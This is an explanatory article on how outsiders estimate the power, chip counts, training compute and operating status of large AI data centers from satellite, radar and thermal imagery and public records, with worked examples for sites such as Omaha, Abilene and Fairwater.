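# Physical signatures of large AI training runs and how far outsiders can detect them

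## Power, heat and computing in a large training run

The physical signatures of a large AI training run are the physical or documentary traces of its data center that outsiders can observe. The computers draw electricity and release it as heat, and their buildings need permits, substations, cooling plant and deliveries of heavy equipment. People without access to the operator's records can see much of this in satellite images, from a public road or in county permit files. Turning these traces into estimates takes some basic physics and arithmetic.

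An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters. A training run is the computation that produces or updates them, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Both use specialized chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs) such as Nvidia's H100 or custom designs such as Google's TPU. Several chips share a server, and a cluster is a large group of servers connected by a fast network so they can work on one job. Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

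Training and inference overlap more than their definitions suggest. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Choosing a move during self-play took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and learning from that move took about 10¹¹ FLOP. Nearly all the computation in that training run was therefore spent running the model, much as in inference.

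### Four questions about a site

Outsiders may want to know where a site is, how large it is, whether it is running, and what it is running. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the others. A building permit can reveal a site's location and planned size long before servers are installed. Waste heat can show that machines are on, but training and inference heat the air in the same way, and only the pattern of power use over time might distinguish them.

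Grid planners care mostly about a data center's size and operation. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, estimates that data centers in the United States used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Its central projection for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, within a range of 521 to 843. Investors can estimate a site's cost from its size with the cost model in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the research organization's public database of large AI sites. The model puts the cost, including buildings and land, at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Reporters look for sites that companies have not announced, and researchers build on their work. Epoch AI, for example, first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*.

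Governments have a legal reason to ask what a site is running. The European Commission presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers may estimate their training compute from the hardware they used. The Joint Research Centre prefers this method, partly because it keeps the model's design confidential. It suggests that regulators could check rough hardware figures against public information, with help from the companies that supply the computing.

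### Why the electricity leaves as heat

IT power is the electric power that servers, storage and network equipment draw. Facility power is IT power plus cooling, conversion losses and lighting.

Because energy is conserved, nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. The chip does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy, and its results leave the building as faint pulses of light in a fiber. NVIDIA lists a maximum power draw of 14.3 kilowatts for its DGX B200 server, which holds eight of the B200 chips that followed the H100, and a heat output of 48,794 BTU per hour, which is also 14.3 kilowatts. *Can an AI Chatbot Help Heat Your House?*, a 2026 conference paper by Umland, Goetzler and colleagues on reusing this heat, also states that nearly all IT electricity becomes heat.

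The rest of the building also turns its electricity into heat. Transformers and power supplies lose energy as heat, lamps warm the rooms, and a chiller expels the heat from its own compressor along with the heat it removes from the building. A site that steadily draws 200 megawatts (MW) must therefore shed about 200 MW of heat.

Air or liquid carries heat away from the chips, and the cooling plant then releases it to the surroundings. Evaporative cooling does this with water, usually in towers, while dry cooling uses fans and coils and consumes little or no water. A few sites pass heat to the ground, a lake or a district heating network. Because the plant has to match the heat load, an outsider who can count and measure the cooling units can estimate the IT power. Behind-the-meter generation (power made and used on site without passing through the utility's meter) complicates this estimate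 because gas turbines also give off waste heat.

The usual measure of overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's energy use divided by the energy use of its IT equipment, often over a year. Estimating capacity requires peak PUE, which is facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. Peak PUE tends to be higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. *PUE Baselining Methods and Resources* (Greenberg and Hammond, 2015) reported a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2 for most of the year at one small government data center, and 1.2 to 1.4 in summer. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. Google's average PUE across its sites in 2025 was 1.09.

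### A worked example

The Joint Research Centre gives the relation between hardware and computation as

C = N × H × L × U

where C is the training computation in FLOP, N the number of chips, H the peak speed of each chip, L the length of the run and U the utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Utilization in language-model training typically falls between 20% and 60%, because chips wait for data to arrive from memory and for other calculations to finish.

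At 40% utilization, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 145 days on 100,000 H100s, a cluster size that xAI's Memphis site reached in July 2024. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so the cluster would perform 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each second and finish the run in 12.5 million seconds. It would pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in just under three days.

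A training run's power draw can be estimated from its servers. NVIDIA rates the H100 chip at up to 700 watts, but each server also contains processors, memory, fans and network cards. NVIDIA says its DGX H100 server, which has eight chips, draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Switches and management computers outside the servers add roughly another 14%, a figure Epoch AI takes from an NVIDIA reference design for a later system.

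| What the figure includes | Per H100 | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | 0.7 kW | 70 MW |
| Chip and its share of the server | 1.3 kW | 130 MW |
| All IT equipment (× 1.14) | 1.48 kW | 148 MW |
| Whole facility at a peak PUE of 1.2 | 1.78 kW | 178 MW |
| Whole facility at a peak PUE of 1.4 | 2.07 kW | 207 MW |

Power estimates for the same number of chips can differ by tens of megawatts, depending on the overheads assumed. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the notes to a separate dataset on GPU clusters, multiplies chip power by 1.82 and then by PUE, with no separate allowance for equipment outside the servers. With the average PUE of 1.14 that it cites for specialized AI facilities in 2023, this gives 145 MW for the whole facility, less than the table gives for the IT equipment alone.

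Over 145 days, IT equipment drawing a constant 148 MW uses about 515 gigawatt-hours. The whole facility uses 617 gigawatt-hours if its total consumption is 1.2 times that of the IT equipment, and 720 if it is 1.4 times. These are upper limits, calculated at maximum power throughout. Epoch AI puts average consumption at AI data centers at 60–80% of capacity, which would reduce the total to roughly 370–580 gigawatt-hours. A steady training run is probably near the upper end of that range.

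A chip that is waiting for data still draws current, so power does not fall in proportion to the arithmetic done, and multiplying the power by the 40% utilization would give too low a figure. Smith and colleagues use "utilization" differently, to mean a server's load relative to its maximum. They assume 80% for training and, in 2030, 20% for inference.

The duration depends heavily on the assumed utilization and number format. The run takes 289 days at 20% utilization and 96 days at 60%. According to the Joint Research Centre, most recent runs last two to four months, so a developer with this target would probably want more chips. Switching to 8-bit numbers doubles the H100's peak speed and, if utilization holds, cuts the run to about 72 days without changing the building or its maximum power. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs already use 8-bit numbers.

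### Newer chips

Sites with different chips can be compared in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would match a site's computing capacity. Epoch AI calculates this from peak 8-bit speed, dividing a site's total by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Manufacturers' data sheets often list double the relevant speed. The higher number applies only with "sparsity", a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic. *H100*, the University of Tübingen's hardware guide for users of its cluster, marks these values with an instruction to halve them. Halving gives 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, roughly the 10¹⁵ used in the example.

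A B200 with its share of the server draws about 1.8 kilowatts, some 40% more than an H100, but its speed advantage is larger. Figures for whole sites reflect this gain in efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW of IT power and 1.02 million H100e, or 0.81 kilowatts per H100e, compared with 1.48 in the example. At Abilene's ratio, the 145-day run would need about 81 MW of IT power and a little over half the energy. Alternatively, the original 148 MW could supply about 183,000 H100e, which would finish the run in about 79 days, assuming that 16-bit speed has risen in proportion and utilization stays the same. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, uses more power per H100e than Abilene, at 1.27 kilowatts (1,037 MW for 818,000 H100e), because the ratio depends on chip design as well as age.

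This is why the records for power and computing grow at different rates. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, an index of its findings, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months.

### From capacity back to computation

An outsider usually has to work backward from megawatts to FLOP. If a site is known to hold H100s and its IT power is estimated at 148 MW, it might hold 71,000 to 140,000 chips, since Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. At 20% to 60% utilization, a run of two to four months would then use between about 7 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The ends of this twelvefold range assume that every error goes in the same direction, but the range would be wider if the chip type were unknown. Even the low end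 is seven times the European threshold, so a crude estimate could support the claim that a site is able to train a model above that threshold, though it would be a poor basis for ranking two developers.

The calculation also assumes that the whole site works on one run, which makes it an upper bound. At each stage, equipment draws or computes less than its capacity. The grid connection gives the loosest bound. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use only around 50% of the connection capacity they request, because they build in redundancy and need room for maintenance. Installed chips may be idle, under repair or waiting for customers. Some of the FLOP go into experiments that the developer discards, and the Joint Research Centre recommends leaving these out of a model's total.

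A site can also run many jobs at once. The same Joint Research Centre report argues that very large clusters are mainly useful for training, since operators can spread inference over smaller sites, but this is a weak guide to how any particular building is used. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) warns that operators can run many workloads in parallel or divide a facility among users, and that the contracts that determine who uses which part are often secret. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model of about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on 16,384 H100s, which by the arithmetic above need about 24 MW of IT power. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, has an estimated 1.1 million H100e, enough for 67 jobs of that size at once. The entire site could finish the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 13 days at 40% utilization.

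Conversely, one job may span several sites. Epoch AI counts buildings as a single data center if they are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart) and share an operator or hardware owner, whether or not a network connects them. Meta's Prometheus in Ohio occupies more than one site. If a developer split the example run evenly between two sites, each would need about 74 MW of IT power and give off half the heat. The European threshold would still apply to the model's total training compute, so an observer would have to find both sites and show that they were training the same model.

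## Estimating a site's size from satellite images

Operators rarely publish a building's IT power, so outsiders have to estimate it from visible equipment. The chips are indoors, but most of the cooling plant stands on the roof or beside the walls. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI said that his team wants to know a site's power first, because computing capacity and cost follow from it, and that cooling equipment is a very useful clue to power. To make an estimate, researchers find the site, identify it as a data center, count and measure the cooling units, and convert the count into megawatts.

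### Finding the site

The resolution of a satellite image is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10 meters per pixel. Vehicles and machinery are too small to see at that resolution, but freshly cleared land and large new roofs are easy to see, and the satellites take images often enough to show when these changes happened. Companies such as Airbus and Vantor sell much sharper images. Prices range from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide by a trained imagery analyst who also contributed to Epoch AI's database.

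Epoch AI found Amazon's data centers in Mississippi by searching satellite images of Madison County, where a news report had placed them. Its researchers noticed a large patch of bare earth, and closer views showed buildings that matched an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. They also find sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in an Ohio business park, they found Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. When images aren't enough, a permit or other document often gives the address.

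Sources disagree about how well a search would work without such leads. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, says that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 MW and might miss smaller ones. The 10 MW figure comes from earlier work. The Federation of American Scientists is less confident, even about sites of 50 to 100 MW or more, because the buildings may look too generic to identify unless the analyst already knows where to look. The Mississippi and Ohio finds fit the more cautious view, since both searches began in a small area where data centers were already known or expected.

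### Recognizing a data center

From above, data halls and warehouses both look like very large buildings with flat, pale roofs. A building with only trucks and loading bays along its edges is probably a warehouse. To identify a data center, Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together. Images at 50 centimeters per pixel are generally sharp enough to show them.

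An analyst has to tell apart two common kinds of cooling equipment before estimating a site's size. A cooling tower, the usual equipment for evaporative cooling, appears from above as a block with one or more round fans several meters across. An air-cooled chiller, a refrigeration machine that blows outside air over coils, looks like a shipping container with a grid of much smaller fans on top. Each chiller at OpenAI's Abilene site has 24 fans. Chillers that pass their heat to water instead of air usually stand indoors, so only the cooling towers are visible.

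Backup generators, most of them diesel, appear as regular rows of thin rectangles along the building, with no fans on top. Gas turbines for main power are larger and have round exhaust stacks. In the United States, a substation is usually an open gray slab covered with transformers and steel frames, while in China and the United Arab Emirates it may be inside its own building. Data centers often have industrial neighbors, so a nearby substation may belong to one of them.

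Substations can provide a rough check on a site's power. At Colossus, xAI's Memphis site, the local utility had labeled one planned substation as 150 MW on a public image. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that a third substation of similar size would also supply about 150 MW, which matched the extra power the utility said xAI had requested. This inference depended on the utility's label, without which an analyst would have had only the size of a concrete slab.

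### From fans to megawatts

A cooling-tower fan 5.5 meters across is smaller than a single Sentinel-2 pixel, but about 18 pixels wide in an image at 30 centimeters per pixel. Counting the small fans on a chiller takes images at least that sharp. From the specifications of several hundred cooling products, Epoch AI worked out how a unit's capacity relates to its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it occupies. It then applies two formulas:

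IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies, lighting and other equipment that the cooling plant must also remove, so cooling capacity should lie between IT power and facility power. The default peak PUE is again 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, although air cooling tends to need a higher value than evaporative cooling.

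Epoch AI's main worked example is Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska. In the caption to a picture of one building, Epoch AI counts seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, and models their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. It compares this with a state permit document that lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts of heat, so the permitted flow equals 48,160 tons, or about 212 MW. The two figures differ by less than 1%.

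However, NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft from Nebraska's environmental regulator, lists twice as many towers, 14 in two buildings. Each tower has two cells, and each cell handles 5,160 gallons per minute. Seven towers would therefore handle only 72,240 gallons per minute, or about 106 MW. The close match holds only if the 210.5 MW covers both buildings. It probably does, because Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the page for the site in its database, lists 79 MW of IT power for each building, and 210 MW of cooling for one such building would make little sense. In that case, the model gives 7.5 MW per cell and the permit 7.6 MW. If the 210.5 MW covered only seven towers, the model would be wrong by a factor of two.

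Even the favorable reading compares the model with a rating, not with measured heat. The conversion from gallons to watts assumes that the water cools by 10 °F (5.6 °C) in the tower, but the actual drop depends on the load and the weather.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases and describes its estimates for them as near-perfect. In other cases, it had to compare its estimates with a reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. The model's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of these values. That range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the largest error was higher before Epoch AI tuned the model, partly on the same reference data.

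Going by product specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity could be twice the model's prediction or half of it, depending on conditions such as fan speed, which a still photograph does not show. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Its overall margin, a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases, is a safer guide than the 77% to 118% range. For one Omaha building, that margin gives 56 to 111 MW of IT power, with a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside those bounds. The range can be wider at a complicated site such as Colossus, which uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus ran from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW.

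Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The fans were part of air-cooled condensers, not cooling towers. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* describes a sealed water loop that is filled once and cooled by 172 twenty-foot fans blowing air over large heat-exchanger fins.

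The Omaha figures show how the error arose. If the 172 Fairwater fans were tower cells like those in Omaha, they would shed 1.3 GW, or 1.6 GW after allowing for their larger area. The two kinds of fan can look much alike from above, but a tower can shed far more heat per fan because evaporating water absorbs a great deal of heat, while a dry system only warms the passing air.

The error matters because Fairwater is among the largest sites under construction. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that each building would use around a gigawatt, though it called its Fairwater estimates more speculative than the others. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists 369 MW of IT power for the first building, or about 440 MW of total facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. It cites satellite images, company disclosures, filings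 and chip data as its basis, but not the cooling model.

### Buildings without visible fans

Standard Amazon Web Services (AWS) buildings have no obvious fans outside, so Epoch AI leaves them out of its cooling model. One of these buildings can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power per rack, but for now outsiders cannot use the main method to measure these buildings, even though Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI computing.

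Floor area gives a cruder estimate of power capacity. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) collected data on 403 very large American data centers, whose facility power capacity averaged about 1,600 watts per square meter of floor. An analyst who knows how many stories a building has can estimate its total floor area and multiply that by the average to get a first guess at its capacity.

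Estimates based on floor area and the national average power per square meter can be far too low for AI sites. Data Center Frontier's *Crusoe Adds 4.5 GW Natural Gas to Fuel AI* puts the Abilene site at 1.2 GW and approximately 4 million square feet, or about 3,200 watts per square meter. The national average would have given 595 MW, about half the planned capacity. A building of 20,000 square meters might have a capacity of 32 MW if it is typical of the 403 sites, or 65 MW if it resembles Abilene. Floor area still has some use as a check on other methods, since the size of the Fairwater building made the 1.5 GW figure look wrong.

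### From megawatts to chips

With an estimate of IT power, an analyst can work out how many chips the building could supply:

Number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover the rest of the server and the equipment outside it. With both included, a B200 draws about 2.05 kilowatts, so a building with 100 MW of IT power could supply about 49,000 B200s. At roughly 2.5 H100e each, that is about 120,000 H100e. For non-Nvidia chips, Epoch AI uses a single factor of 1.74 for both overheads.

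The type of chip is usually unknown, and satellite images can't show it. Epoch AI infers it from its separate estimates of which companies own which chips, assuming that a chip enters service one quarter after its sale. For example, it would assume that a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025 contains B200s, and that a Google building that opened in early 2026 contains a mixture of two generations of Google's TPU. This method risks some circular reasoning, because the estimates of what xAI and Amazon own come partly from Epoch AI's study of their data centers. Epoch AI says it uses only the ownership data that is independent of that study.

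In Omaha, the choice of assumed chip affects the size estimate more than any plausible error in the power estimate. Epoch AI assigns every building there the same 79 MW of IT power, including two whose sites have only been cleared.

| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | Computing capacity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 H100e |
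| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 H100e |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 H100e |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 H100e |

Epoch AI's estimate of capacity nearly triples between the first and third buildings because it assumes newer chips in the third. If Google installed newer chips in an old building, the building's computing capacity could rise similarly with no change visible from above. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number and type of chips are hard to determine from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists, which reports their argument, accepts that images cannot show the chips but considers broad estimates of capacity worthwhile. It adds that pictures taken before the roof goes on might show how many rows of racks a hall will hold.

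### Six estimates for Abilene

Abilene is easier to assess because several companies have published figures for it. Crusoe is developing the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI collected six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from direct reports and others from its own cooling and chip models. It chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value, rather than the midpoint of about 165 MW.

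Two calculations support that choice. Crusoe planned 1.2 GW across eight buildings, or 150 MW each. It also planned for up to 50,000 chips per building. At 2.05 kilowatts per chip, that many chips would need about 103 MW of IT power, and a peak PUE of 1.4 brings each building's total to 144 MW.

Data Center Frontier reports that the plan is for up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s" per building. An NVL72 is a rack of 72 B200 chips, but Epoch AI has found that such phrases usually refer to individual chips. If the figure did mean racks, each building would hold 3.6 million chips and need more than 7 GW, which even a poor estimate of power from the cooling equipment would rule out.

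Oracle's later disclosures agree with these figures. According to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*, Oracle announced in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with a combined 618 MW. That is exactly 103 MW per building. However, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* notes that Crusoe had already reported the same IT power per building, so this is not a blind test of the cooling model.

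Oracle's chip deliveries are a better check on the count. Oracle delivered 131,000 GPUs to Abilene in the quarter to August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter, which implies about 200,000 over the two quarters. If the first two buildings were already full, those GPUs would fill four more buildings at 50,000 each.

### Reading the stages of construction

Images of a site taken over time can show when its computing capacity is likely to become available. The Federation of American Scientists divides construction into site clearing, layout of the data halls, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of cooling and substations, and commissioning, when engineers test the finished plant. Sentinel-2 images are often sharp enough to follow the early stages, but seeing the cooling units requires sharper images.

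The same report used this sequence to check announcements about a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced the start of construction on October 15, 2024, and an image from the day before did show disturbed ground. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image taken 18 days earlier showed that some foundations were still missing, and the steel wasn't close to complete until around August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also missed its deadline of starting operation by the third quarter of 2025. The roof was still unfinished that November, and by then Khazna had moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

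Installing and testing servers, the last stage, is the hardest to date from satellite images because it changes little outside the building. Epoch AI estimates when this stage ends from typical delays. It judged the first two Omaha buildings to be operational six and eight months after their roofs were complete. For a Texas site still at the framing stage, it took the expected completion date from a state filing and added six months. Fairwater's first building looked complete on January 28, 2026, but Microsoft gave April 16 as the date it became operational. Waste heat and moving fans can give more direct evidence that machines are on.

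At Abilene, Epoch AI also looked at parked cars to judge whether buildings were in use. Buildings 3 and 4 seemed finished on March 24, 2026, but had fewer cars beside them than the two buildings already operating. A month later, Oracle reported only 200 MW in operation, about the capacity of the first two buildings. Epoch AI estimated that Buildings 3 and 4 began operating in late May. That may be slightly early, since Oracle's figures imply that only about 69,000 GPUs were delivered in the quarter to May, and two buildings need 100,000.

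Forecasts made this way have tended to predict dates somewhat too early. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) listed the first phase of Fairwater as due in March 2026, about a month before Microsoft's date. It also predicted that Abilene would pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026. That takes seven buildings at 147 MW each, and Oracle had delivered six by September.

Epoch AI now estimates an operating start date of early November for Abilene's last two buildings. Building 8 looked in late March roughly as Building 3 had in September, and the estimate assumes that Building 3 took another seven months to start operating. Using the late-May date for Building 3 instead would make the estimate about a month later. Such comparisons work best when the same builder repeats a design. Plans can also change during construction. By May 2026, Microsoft had regraded part of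 the Fairwater site to make room for nine more buildings in a new layout, so the earlier earthworks no longer indicated the site's final size.

### Radar

Optical satellites need daylight and a clear sky, so a series of images of a cloudy region may have gaps of weeks. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works at night and in cloudy weather. As the Alaska Satellite Facility explains, a SAR satellite sends out microwave pulses, which pass through cloud, and records the echoes from the ground. A related technique, interferometric SAR, compares the echoes from different passes to map ground movement.

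The Space Review's *Seeing through the storm* shows optical and radar images of Intel's chip factory under construction in Ohio. Clouds hide part of the optical view, but the radar image shows the layout of the structures and their metal foundations. The images come from EOS Data Analytics, a company that sells such imagery, so they probably show radar at its best. At a data center site, radar could help date the appearance of foundations, steel or large equipment during a cloudy month. Estimating the data center's power would still require an optical image sharp enough to identify the cooling units and count their fans. The Federation of American Scientists says more research is needed on using radar and other sensors to track data centers.

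## Heat, vapor and moving fans as signs that a site is running

Cooling units show how much heat a data center could shed, but an idle building has the same units as a busy one. To tell the two apart, outsiders look for signs that the cooling equipment is running. Thermal cameras on satellites, aircraft and drones can detect warm equipment, and ordinary images sometimes show spinning fans or clouds of condensed vapor.

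### From radiance to surface temperature

Every surface emits infrared radiation, and it emits more as it gets warmer. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the total:

M = ε × σ × T⁴

where M is the power emitted per square meter, T the temperature in kelvins and σ a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴. The emissivity, ε, is the surface's emission as a fraction of what a perfect emitter would give off at the same temperature. At everyday temperatures the radiation is strongest at wavelengths around 10 micrometers, about twenty times longer than visible light.

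A satellite measures radiance, the power that reaches it from a particular direction within a band of wavelengths. For Landsat, the American government's long-running series of Earth-observation satellites, analysts convert the radiance L into a "brightness temperature":

T = K₂ / ln(K₁ / L + 1)

K₁ and K₂ are constants for the band. The result is the temperature at which a perfect emitter would produce the measured radiance, so it still needs correcting for the surface's emissivity and for the air between the surface and the sensor.

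Concrete and painted metal usually have an emissivity above 0.9. Bare metal can be below 0.3, and it also reflects the cold sky, so a hot steel duct may look colder than the gravel beside it. At a wavelength of 11 micrometers, an emissivity error of 0.01 shifts the calculated temperature by about 0.7 K. *Dynamics of Urban Heat Island in Lafia, Nasarawa State of Nigeria* (2025) uses a common procedure that estimates how much of each pixel is vegetation and corrects the temperature accordingly. This correction works for fields and towns but poorly for the metal parts of a chiller.

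Water vapor in the air absorbs some of the infrared radiation travelling from the surface to a satellite. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) explains that satellites measuring sea temperature correct for this by comparing two channels, near 11 and 12 micrometers. HotSat-2, a satellite that the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, has much finer resolution but works at about 3.7 to 5 micrometers, so it can't make this comparison. Its absolute temperature readings are therefore less certain, on land as well as at sea.

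Comparing temperatures within one image is safer than relying on absolute values. *HeatMat* (2026), a computer simulation of city heat, reproduced the pattern of warm and cool areas in a Landsat image of Detroit, but its absolute temperatures were different. The paper suggests that uncorrected Landsat data may explain the difference. Temperature readings for two chillers of the same model, seen through the same air, should have nearly the same errors, so a clear difference between the readings probably means that one chiller is running at a higher load.

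Sunshine can heat a dark roof more than the machines beneath it do. Roofs lose much of that heat overnight, so equipment that produces its own heat is easiest to see in the hours before dawn. The World Meteorological Organization's entry *Satellite: HOTSAT-2* says that HotSat-2 crosses the equator at noon, which implies another crossing around midnight. The midnight pass should be better for detecting running equipment, because during the day the sensor also picks up sunlight reflected from the ground.

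### What one pixel contains

A thermal pixel records an average of everything inside it. Suppose a data center has 500 square meters of cooling equipment that is 20 K warmer than its surroundings. A Landsat thermal pixel is 100 meters wide and covers 10,000 square meters. If all the equipment lies within one pixel, it fills 5% of the area and raises the reading by about 0.05 × 20 = 1 K.

| Pixel width | Share of pixel filled by the equipment | Rise in the reading |
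|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 0.2% | 0.04 K |
| 100 m | 5% | 1 K |
| 3.5 m | up to 100% | up to 20 K, over about 40 pixels |

Landsat can measure a rise of 1 K, but two neighboring roofs can differ by more than that because of color alone. HotSat-2 has a resolution of 3.5 meters, so a pixel can fit entirely within one large cooling unit, such as one of the twenty-foot fans at Microsoft's Fairwater site. If a lone chiller were 20 K warmer than its surroundings and as narrow as a shipping container, about 2.4 meters, it would fill roughly 70% of a pixel centered on it, and that pixel would show a difference of about 14 K. Chillers packed side by side would show a difference closer to 20 K.

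### Why a heat image rarely gives megawatts

Even a perfect temperature map would miss most of a site's heat, because little of it leaves as radiation. For equipment with an emissivity of 0.95, at 40 °C in surroundings of 20 °C, the Stefan–Boltzmann law gives a net radiation of 120 watts per square meter. Over 10,000 square meters, that comes to about 1.2 MW, or about 1% of the heat from a site shedding 100 MW.

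At a dry-cooled site the rest leaves in moving air. The heat that air carries is

P = ρ × c × Q × ΔT

where ρ is the air's density, c its specific heat, Q the volume passing each second and ΔT its rise in temperature. To remove 100 MW with air that warms by 10 K, fans must move about 8,300 cubic meters every second. If they move twice as much, the air warms by only 5 K and the equipment looks cooler, although the heat load is the same. A thermal image does not show Q. It barely shows the warm air either, because satellite sensors use wavelengths at which air is nearly transparent.

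Evaporative cooling hides the load even better. Much of the heat leaves in the vapor, so a cooling tower can look cooler than a dry unit shedding just as much heat.

Heat released into water is easier to track. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* cites a 2006 study that used satellites to trace warm water up to 100 kilometers from the outfall of a South Korean nuclear plant of about 5,900 MW. The plant discharged the water at the surface in one place, which few data centers do.

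Thermal images of a site taken at several known power draws would show how surface temperature varies with load for that equipment, though weather and fan speed would also affect the temperature. Without such a calibration, a thermal image mainly shows which units are on.

### SatVu's image of Rockdale

The best-known thermal satellite image of a large computing site shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) published it at 3.5-meter resolution. The company said the image showed distinct heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and that it made clear which parts of the site were active.

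These claims come from the vendor, SatVu, whose announcement included no temperatures, power estimate or meter readings to check them against. A warm transformer is also weaker evidence than a warm chiller, because a transformer loses some energy as heat whenever it is connected, even if it supplies no servers.

SatVu's image was probably about two years old when it came out in December 2025, although the company described it as showing "near-real-time activity". Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* says that SatVu most likely took it in 2023, before its first satellite failed. The European Space Agency's *About HotSat-1* says that satellite worked from June to December 2023. SatVu did not name the facility, though Space.com notes that Riot Platforms has a 700 MW mine in Rockdale.

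HotSat-2 has since restored the service. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) released the satellite's first images in May, showing energy sites in Cuba, India and Australia. SatVu says it imaged the Cuban refinery two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. Commercial operations began in June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026).

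Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes an experiment in which analysts outside the company combined its HotSat-1 images with optical images and other public evidence, and concluded that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was likely operational. This supports using thermal images to detect activity, but a reactor sheds heat differently from a data center, and outsiders could not check the conclusion on the ground.

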